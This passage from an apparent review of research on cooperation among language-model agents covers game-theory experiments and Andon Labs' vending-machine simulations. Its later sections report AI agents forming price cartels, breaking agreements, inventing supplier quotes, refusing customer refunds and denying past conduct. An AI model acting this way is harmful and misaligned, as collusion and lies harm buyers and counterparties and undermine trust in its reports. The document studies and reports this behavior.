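Selection caused most of the collapse in the large groups. When Willis and colleagues formed groups entirely from Claude's or GPT's collective strategies, with no copying, the common pool stayed productive at every group size. But 64 of Gemini's collective strategies together reached only about half of the possible welfare even without copying, so that part of the failure came from the model.

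Small groups do better partly because they sometimes consist entirely of collective users, whose high earnings attract imitators. If half of the population is collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. The temptation to contribute nothing in the public goods game is also much stronger in a large group, because a player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% of it in a group of 64.

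GPT-5.4 Mini produced some of the most cooperative outcomes in the Moran process, yet its selfish strategies made up 65% of the large-group population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. With the plain prompt, its aggressive strategies defected almost constantly in two-player matches and earned little more than 1 point a round, because their partners retaliated. In a large anonymous group, players cannot single out a defector, so the same behavior probably becomes an advantage.

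### Competition between teams

The remaining two experiments had no selection. No agent died out or copied a more successful one, so any change in cooperation came from how the models responded to the prompt and to one another.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested the theory that repeated play and rivalry between groups promote cooperation among people when combined, but not separately. Six copies of a small open model played matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that either player could leave early. In one condition, every agent played every other agent for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three played only against their rivals for the highest team score. In the combined condition, agents on teams played both teammates and rivals, and pursued both goals. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model.

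| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it also gave the least accurate answers when Tonini and Galke questioned the models about the game.

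The instructions can explain the increase without any deeper effect of rivalry. With the payoffs in the prompt (5, 3, 1 and 0), two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent playing for the team score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. Six of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between teammates, and none were under team rivalry alone. Tonini and Galke trace the higher average mainly to matches within teams.

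They also measured agents' first moves against an opponent whose name and team the agents couldn't see. Cooperation was again highest in the combined condition for Qwen3 (39%) and Phi-4 (43%), compared with 26–29% in the other two conditions. But in the combined condition an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate, so cooperating more with strangers fit the agents' stated goals. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require a condition with the same teams, partners and goals but no opposing team to beat.

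### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

Zhu and colleagues ran the donor game with eight models, all from 2025 except GPT-4o Mini. They instructed every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to maximize its own expected payoff. No pair met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then chose a tone, from praise through neutral comment to harsh criticism, and wrote a message that all agents could read from then on.

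The table gives cooperation rates in games that the prompt described as continuing indefinitely, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
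| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |

Six of the eight models, counting DeepSeek's two modes separately, gave nothing when no one else would learn what they did. When recipients could tell others, some of these six gave at least 94% of the time and the rest about 70%. This effect is large for agents instructed to be selfish, and it matches the equilibrium analysis, in which cooperation requires both future interactions and other agents who learn what happened. Cooperation also generally rose as Zhu and colleagues gave future payoffs more weight.

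Gossip did not guarantee the high-trust state. The results for Qwen3 vary so much between runs that some must have ended close to full cooperation and others with hardly any. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, populations of the same model under the same rules could end with either high or low cooperation.

The gossip condition changed the prompt as well as the flow of information. The prompt warned donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about their choice, and reminded agents that others might act on past messages. The warning alone could make a model cooperate more, but one of the control experiments suggests that the warning isn't enough. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply, although donors still knew that a public signal would follow. Cooperation recovered when the signals had an agreed meaning, but several models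 still cooperated less than with written messages.

Agents also acted on the reports they read. When Zhu and colleagues added a player who never gave anything, the others gave to it less and less as reports accumulated. Most models also withstood two players who never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism, because agents compared the messages with their own experience.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning cooperate when it serves their interests, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. In games with a known last round, where giving never serves the giver's interests, the reasoning models gave little even with gossip, and some chat models gave a lot. But these are different models from different developers. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 played both with and without reasoning, and its two modes behaved almost identically in the indefinite games.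 The published scores also imply that these games stopped after eight rounds, so it is unclear whether a reputation built by gossip would last much longer.

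## Repetition compared with reputation, mediators and contracts

Gossip led agents with selfish instructions to give more, because it changed what giving earned them. Other rules can have the same effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compares four of them using the same games and models: repetition with one partner, reputation with changing partners, a mediator that can play on the players' behalf, and a contract under which players pay each other.

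### Four games and one goal

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 3 points, mutual cooperation 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. The other games are:

- **Public goods.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
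- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 and earn that price if they match. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by one pays until both charge 2.
- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds. Each earns 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. A second player who keeps the proceeds of an investment gets 20 and leaves the first with nothing.

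The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3 30B, a small open model. In every prompt, Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximize its own total points. They also asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to think step by step, so only Gemini without reasoning answered immediately.

In the repetition and reputation games, Tewolde and colleagues used a prompt that told the models there was an 80% chance of another round and showed them the last three rounds. Every game actually lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it. They ran each combination of models three times.

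### How the rules work

With these payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, repetition makes cooperating worthwhile if the partner is at least 25% likely to play grim trigger.

With the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. An extended version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can help players tell whether a defection was a justified punishment.

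A mediator announces in advance what it will play for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. These are the points for the player whose choice stands at the left:

| | The other delegates | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to a mediator earns at least as many points as defecting, whatever the other player does, and more if the other player also delegates. Cooperating in a repeated game, by contrast, earns less than defecting in any round where the partner defects. The advantage of delegating depends on the mediator's design, because a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates lets the other player earn 3 points by defecting.

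A contract attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a player who defects must pay the other 2 points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Once both players have signed the contract, cooperating earns a player one point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. With a payment of only 1 point, the two moves would earn the same.

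Each model proposed one of these mediators or contracts, and the models then voted for the proposals they approved of. The program picked one at random from those with the most votes. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, it was an equilibrium for all players to delegate under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did.

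Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can support cooperation in equilibrium, given enough information about the past and a high enough continuation probability. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each rule, so the theorem doesn't predict which rule will work best.

### Defection in a single round

Without any of these rules, the five newer models nearly always defected, and in most cases defected every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in only about 20% of cases. Cooperating lowered its score in the prisoner's dilemma, where it averaged 0.72 points, less than the minimum of 1 point guaranteed to a player who always defects. The other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

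Selfish incentives aren't the only obstacle to cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better outcome, in which both players cooperate.

### How much each rule achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, calculated from the published average payoffs. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

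| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, they show only how often the first player invested. The players' combined payoff is 20 whether the second player shares or keeps everything, so the high scores there don't measure the second player's trustworthiness.

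Contracts and mediators did best on average, but they had little or no advantage over repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues also tested that game with four other combinations of continuation probability and record length, and repetition achieved 84% to 86%. The higher average for contracts and mediators comes from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round even when playing repeatedly with the same partner.

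Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, from 77% to 41% in the prisoner's dilemma, or to 36% with the extended record. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity. The mixture of models may also have contributed to the drop, because two cooperative models can keep playing each other under repetition, while under reputation every model regularly meets the less cooperative ones.

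The extended record lowered the average from 32% to 23%, although in theory it should help. Most of this drop comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extended record did better than the short one in two of the five settings, so it's unclear whether the extra information does harm in general.

### Results by model

These are the average payoffs over the four games, on the same scale.

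| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 9% | 13% | 14% | −13% | 9% |
| Repetition | 62% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation | 38% | 28% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, extended record | 27% | 15% | 9% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
| Mediator | 86% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 24% | 58% |
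| Contract | 56% | 106% | 114% | 83% | 45% | 78% |

A model that cooperates often can still earn little, because contracts move points between players. One model can earn more than full cooperation would give it while another loses points. In the public goods game with contracts, the group came close to full cooperation, but Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. Claude's average varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

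GPT-4o did worst with a mediator because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it identified the best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Qwen3 also delegated inconsistently. Failing to delegate is especially harmful in the public goods game, where a mediator that cooperates only if all three players delegate will defect for the other two if one doesn't.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the Gemini 3 models perform best overall, but the ranking depends on the rule. The Gemini models led under mediators and contracts, and by a small margin under repetition. Under reputation, the two Gemini versions had the lowest payoffs. They were probably exploited, at least in the public goods game with the extended record, where Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95 points, less than the minimum of 1 for a player who never contributes. The ranking covers only the Flash version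 of Gemini 3.

### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated how the mix of models would change if users kept switching to those that earned more. They used replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. All six models start with equal shares. Each step multiplies a model's share by e to the power of 0.1 times its average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If one model keeps earning half a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 5% a step, or almost 150-fold in 100 steps.

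| Rule | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, this process drives out GPT-4o, which removes most of the remaining cooperation. Under repetition, mediators or contracts, it drives out models that fail to cooperate. Reputation has no entry because its payoffs come from a mixed pool rather than separate pairings.

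This calculation only reweights the results of games already played, and no model learned anything during it. The near-perfect scores reflect the most successful pairings among six models, each of which played only three times. They are good evidence that cooperating was advantageous under these rules, but weaker evidence that a real market would reach the same state. In the large anonymous groups of the previous section, a similar process of copying successful players destroyed cooperation.

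### The reasons the models gave

GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. The most common reasons, even for cooperating, were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. The models often cited trust and the chance to influence the partner's later moves under repetition and reputation, but rarely under the other rules. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mostly in explanations from Claude and Gemini, and never under reputation.

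Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand why a selfish player should cooperate under these rules. The stronger models' payoffs support that reading. But the prompt included an instruction to maximize their own points, so the models' talk of doing so doesn't show what they would care about without it.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Two 2025 studies reported that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning from four developers in single-round games. In its public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that doubles. Unlike the prompts in *CoopEval*, its prompts stated no goal and described trust, future interaction and preferable strategies as "uncertain". The table shows the number of cooperative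 choices in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning, with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The very large drops are between separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in the table tested both with and without reasoning, and its cooperation barely fell with reasoning on. However, Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, and its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one example, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't asked for that. Reasoning may thus have led GPT-4o to adopt the selfish goal that Tewolde and colleagues wrote into their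 prompts.

The difference persisted when groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time, while groups of GPT-4o nearly always cooperated. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used longer public goods games among seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three from them. The prompts again included no goal. Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer.

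| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free-riding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

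Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort. The figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run. All the reasoning models are from OpenAI, so the pattern could also reflect how that developer trained them. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs or described the game as a community project, Llama still contributed far more than o1-mini.

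*CoopEval* neither confirms nor refutes these findings. Its only matched pair is Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions almost always defected in single rounds, so reasoning could hardly reduce cooperation further. Under repetition and with a mediator, their payoffs differed by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

Tewolde and colleagues find that recent models defect even without reasoning, which they see as a change from earlier studies. They suggest that this may be because developers are training all their models on text written by reasoning models. The instruction to maximize points is a simpler explanation, since a similar instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defect in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

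Cooperation can also break down without reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, playing without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25% when it saw 80. Thinking modes made almost no difference in Affonso's battery. Reasoning lowered cooperation in some models and prompts from 2024 and early 2025, but these results don't establish a general effect.

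### A safety problem or competent play

Researchers disagree about whether single-round defection is a safety problem. Those who think it is argue that agents will sometimes deal with strangers they never meet again, where nobody keeps records or enforces contracts. The reasoning models in the 2025 studies defected without being told to be selfish, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation may need targeted training because greater capability doesn't produce it.

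*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for this view, because the agents in its experiments lost nothing by helping and unconditional cooperation was the best policy. Yet 39.3% of the private thoughts that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting contained clear reasoning for defection, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The paper notes that these thoughts may rationalize a choice they did not cause.

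The other view is that a model told to maximize its points in a single round should defect. A company would not want its purchasing agent to lose money as GPT-4o lost points. Tewolde and colleagues call defection a safety concern, but they also argue that making models kinder through prompts or training works only if users and developers choose to do it, and that competition favors those who don't. They prefer rules under which even selfish agents do best by cooperating. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* therefore presents cooperation as depending on the infrastructure that designers choose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), from the same line of research, studies whether signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

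The defections in *CoopEval* fit the second view better, since the models did what the prompt asked and most of them cooperated once the rules made it in their interest. Better payoffs would not have fixed o3's failure to help, however, because helping already took nothing from its own payoff. The rules also need enforcement. In these experiments, the program carried out every contract and the mediator always acted as promised, so no model could sign and then refuse to pay. In settings without such enforcement, how an agent behaves on its own still matters.

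Cooperation between agents can also harm others. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same rules could support collusion. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, full cooperation means that two competing sellers both charge the highest price.

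## Simulated businesses and mixed teams of agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models can email each other and agree on prices. Unlike the traveler's dilemma, the simulation includes customers, who pay more when the sellers agree to charge high prices.

### A year with a vending machine

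In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to overcharge it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that can't pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with ten or twenty moves in most repeated games. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

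Models were unreliable at this task when *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. Current models usually last the year, and GPT-6 Astra finishes it with $15,515 on average.

The Arena version puts several of these machines at the same location, each run by a different agent. The agents may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores them individually. Pricing is therefore a repeated social dilemma. A seller cooperates with its rivals by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting them. Unlike the players in most of the earlier experiments, the sellers can negotiate before they set prices. They also know when the year ends, so by backward induction no price agreement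 should hold.

### Six games in July 2026

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, played six Arena games. Inc. Russia reports that all three models made price agreements and broke some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost them $1.50, and Sol argued that everyone would profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

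Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never acted.

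A simplified example shows why the one-cent cut was tempting. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines that tie for the lowest price.

| Prices | Daily profit of the seller that cuts first | Daily profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

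The price cut earns an extra $12.70 on the first day. If the others respond only by matching it, the seller that cut first loses 10 cents a day from then on, so it would take 127 days to cancel the gain from the breach. Tit-for-tat is therefore a much weaker punishment here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

A harsher response could keep sellers to the agreement. If one breach would drive the price down to $1.50 for good, ending everyone's profit, the grim trigger formula gives a daily threshold of δ = 0.66. With most of a year still ahead, that threshold is easy to meet, apart from the problem of the known last day. Whether an agreement lasts therefore depends on whether sellers expect a breach to lead to a price war or a one-cent price cut.

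Opus broke 11 agreements over the six games, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts don't account for how many agreements each model made, and Opus proposed or joined price cartels in every game. It tried to divide the market by type of product, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. It also became a wholesaler, offered its rivals discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

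At one point Opus recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

Opus set its record average of $11,182 in the single-player version, which has no rivals to collude with or betray. Its broken agreements therefore don't explain the record, although TechRepublic links the two. In the Arena, Sol won and broke far fewer agreements than Opus.

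### Who pays when sellers cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the players gain or lose, so mutual cooperation looks like the best result for everyone. A price agreement has the same structure for the sellers, but most of their gain comes from the buyers. Suppose competition would lower the price of a bottle to $1.60 and raise sales from 30 a day to 40.

| | Competition | Agreement kept |
|---|---|---|
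| Price | $1.60 | $2.15 |
| Bottles sold a day | 40 | 30 |
| Sellers' combined daily profit | $4.00 | $19.50 |

The sellers gain $15.50 a day. The 30 remaining buyers each pay 55 cents more, or $16.50 in all. The other ten no longer buy. If the highest prices they would pay are spread evenly between $1.60 and $2.15, they lose another $2.75 in value. Buyers lose $19.25 in total, which is $3.75 more than the sellers gain.

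A high-trust equilibrium between the sellers is therefore bad for everyone else. Breaking the agreement can help buyers if it starts a price war, though Sol's price cut saved them only a cent a bottle. The mechanisms that support cooperation in other games would also support a cartel. Sol asked management to fine its rival, which is the kind of enforcement that the contracts in *CoopEval* provide automatically. If management had agreed to enforce the price floor, the sellers could have trusted each other more, and customers would have paid higher prices.

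### Controlled pricing experiments

Before language models could run a shop, economists were already studying whether pricing programs collude. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs, which find profitable prices by trial and error, can learn to keep prices above the competitive level when they compete repeatedly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the concern autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which high prices emerge although nobody designed the programs to collude.

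*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, January 2024, revised August 2026) extended these experiments to language models. Models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers, and they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Results were similar in auctions.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since a seller that is bad at pricing may also charge too much. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for the reasons behind the prices and found that concern about starting a price war contributed. As with grim trigger, the expected retaliation keeps prices high without anyone having to propose an agreement. By contrast, when Sol cut its price by one cent in the Arena, it either didn't expect serious retaliation or wasn't deterred by it.

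Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose, much as Pal and colleagues had seen one added sentence turn cooperation into defection. A company could raise its prices above the competitive level, possibly without meaning to, by using a prompt that never mentions rivals or collusion. Regulators could not detect this by searching the prompt for an instruction to collude, and Fish and colleagues warn that such agents pose unusual problems for regulation.

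Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested models in a market with several products, where each firm decides how much of each to produce and the total supply sets the price. The agents divided the market. To see why this is profitable, suppose two firms can each sell two products, production is free, and each product's price is $12 minus the number of units supplied. If both firms sell both products and each maximizes its own profit given the other's output, each supplies 4 units of each product at $4 and earns $32. If each firm sells only one product, and not the same one, it can supply 6 units at $6 and earn $36.

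- If both firms sell both products, each supplies four units of each. The price is $4, and each firm earns $32.
- If each firm sells only one product, it supplies six units. The price is $6, and each firm earns $36.

Each firm earns $4 more, while buyers pay a 50% higher price and get six units of each product instead of eight. A firm that broke the arrangement could add three units of its rival's product and earn another $9 until the rival responded. By the grim trigger formula, the division can last if δ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Opus 5 tried to negotiate a similar division by product in the Arena.

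Both studies date from 2024, though Fish and colleagues have continued to update theirs. Newer work examines ways to reduce such collusion, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets where the sellers run on different models, as in the Arena.

### From one release to the next

A Claude model had also organized a cartel before the July games. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to the unofficial blog Claude World, the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Opus as writing afterwards, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus also steered its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

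Andon Labs has since published tests of several newer models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less collusion than before, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it returned. The newest results are in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on September 24, 2026.

| Models in the Arena | Price agreements |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organized a cartel of all four |
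| Claude Opus 4.8 and rivals | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

Collusion by Claude models fell with Opus 4.8, rose with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5. These results show no steady trend that would help predict the next release's behavior. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs, so its collusion was not limited to the vending machine simulation.

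The rivals changed in every round, and a model may look more law-abiding than it is if its rivals are unwilling to collude. Opus 5.5 itself decided against collusion, however, even if GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 would also have refused. Andon Labs found that it considered and rejected collusion about 30 times.

Each comparison still rests on a handful of games. Even without rivals, results vary widely from run to run. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 at $11,182, give or take $2,094, so its lead over Opus 4.7, at $10,937, is too small to mean much. The difference between joining cartels in six out of six games and joining them in none of four is clearer, but so few games don't give a reliable rate.

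### Rivals, suppliers and customers

The September models did not collude, but they did deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its last distributor had charged. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

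Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window (the text it can currently read) or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This excludes memory errors, which are common over a simulated year. The test is stricter than Shi and colleagues' count of broken announcements.

The table brings together the conduct that Andon Labs and the press reports describe for five of the models.

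| Model | Toward rivals | Toward suppliers | Toward customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Cartels in all six games, 11 agreements broken | Invented competing offers | Paid $8.54 in refunds over six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a cartel, two agreements broken | No lies observed | Paid $655 in refunds over six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion | Invented past prices | Refused refunds |
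| GPT-6 Sol | No collusion | Lied about quotes and kept goods it had not paid for | Sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied, but no collusion | Lied about quotes and hid duplicate shipments | Refused most refunds |

Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 behaved badly toward all three groups, while the other three models treated some groups better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement it had proposed to its rivals, but it paid customers about 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5 did. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels, as its predecessor had done, but still invented quotes. An agent's treatment of one group therefore doesn't reliably predict how it treats the others.

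The incentives also differ between the groups. Refunds reduce the bank balance that decides the score, and in one run Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. The part of the single-player prompt that sets the goal includes no limits on how the model may earn money. TechRepublic recommends that companies write such limits into the instructions, including a ban on coordinating prices with competitors. Running the same Arena games with and without that ban would show how much of the collusion it prevents.

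### What the agents knew

According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. The models may therefore have treated the year as a game in which bluffing and price-fixing are legitimate moves, much as an honest person may lie at poker. No real customer went without a refund, and management's automatic replies gave the models little reason to expect a penalty. The researchers also regarded the results as individual observations rather than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability.

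Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this makes the results irrelevant. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown the same of current models. The September games support his case. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion in the same kind of simulation, so an artificial setting is not enough to make a model form cartels. Nobody has tested whether Opus 5 would have formed them with real money and customers.

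In the July games, the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but human names hid which models these were. Opus 5 therefore had no direct way to favor or punish a rival because of its developer, and the three models all came from different developers. The earlier cartel included two Claude models, but Opus 4.6 recruited Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the same terms. To test whether models favor their own family, researchers would need to keep the rivals the same and change only the model names that the agents see.

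## Why the studies disagree and what a cooperation score can support

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than any other model in Affonso's games, while Claude Opus 5 broke more price agreements than either of its rivals in Andon Labs' experiment. Results for GPT and Gemini models seem to conflict just as sharply. The experiments also differ in instructions, opponents and length, which explains some of the conflicts.

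### The conflicting results side by side

| Study | Model | Instruction | Opponents | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-5 | Reward is total points | Five models, including itself | 10 announced rounds | Defected only in the last round |
| Affonso | GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano | Rules and payoffs | Models and programs | Mostly 10 announced rounds | Cooperated in 6.3% and 1.5% of rounds |
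| Yue and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | Maximize expected payoff | Models and two programs | 80% chance of another round | Averaged 1.836 points a round (steady mutual cooperation earns 2) |
| Affonso | Gemini 3 Flash | Rules and payoffs | Models and programs | Mostly 10 announced rounds | Forgave 0.3% of defections |
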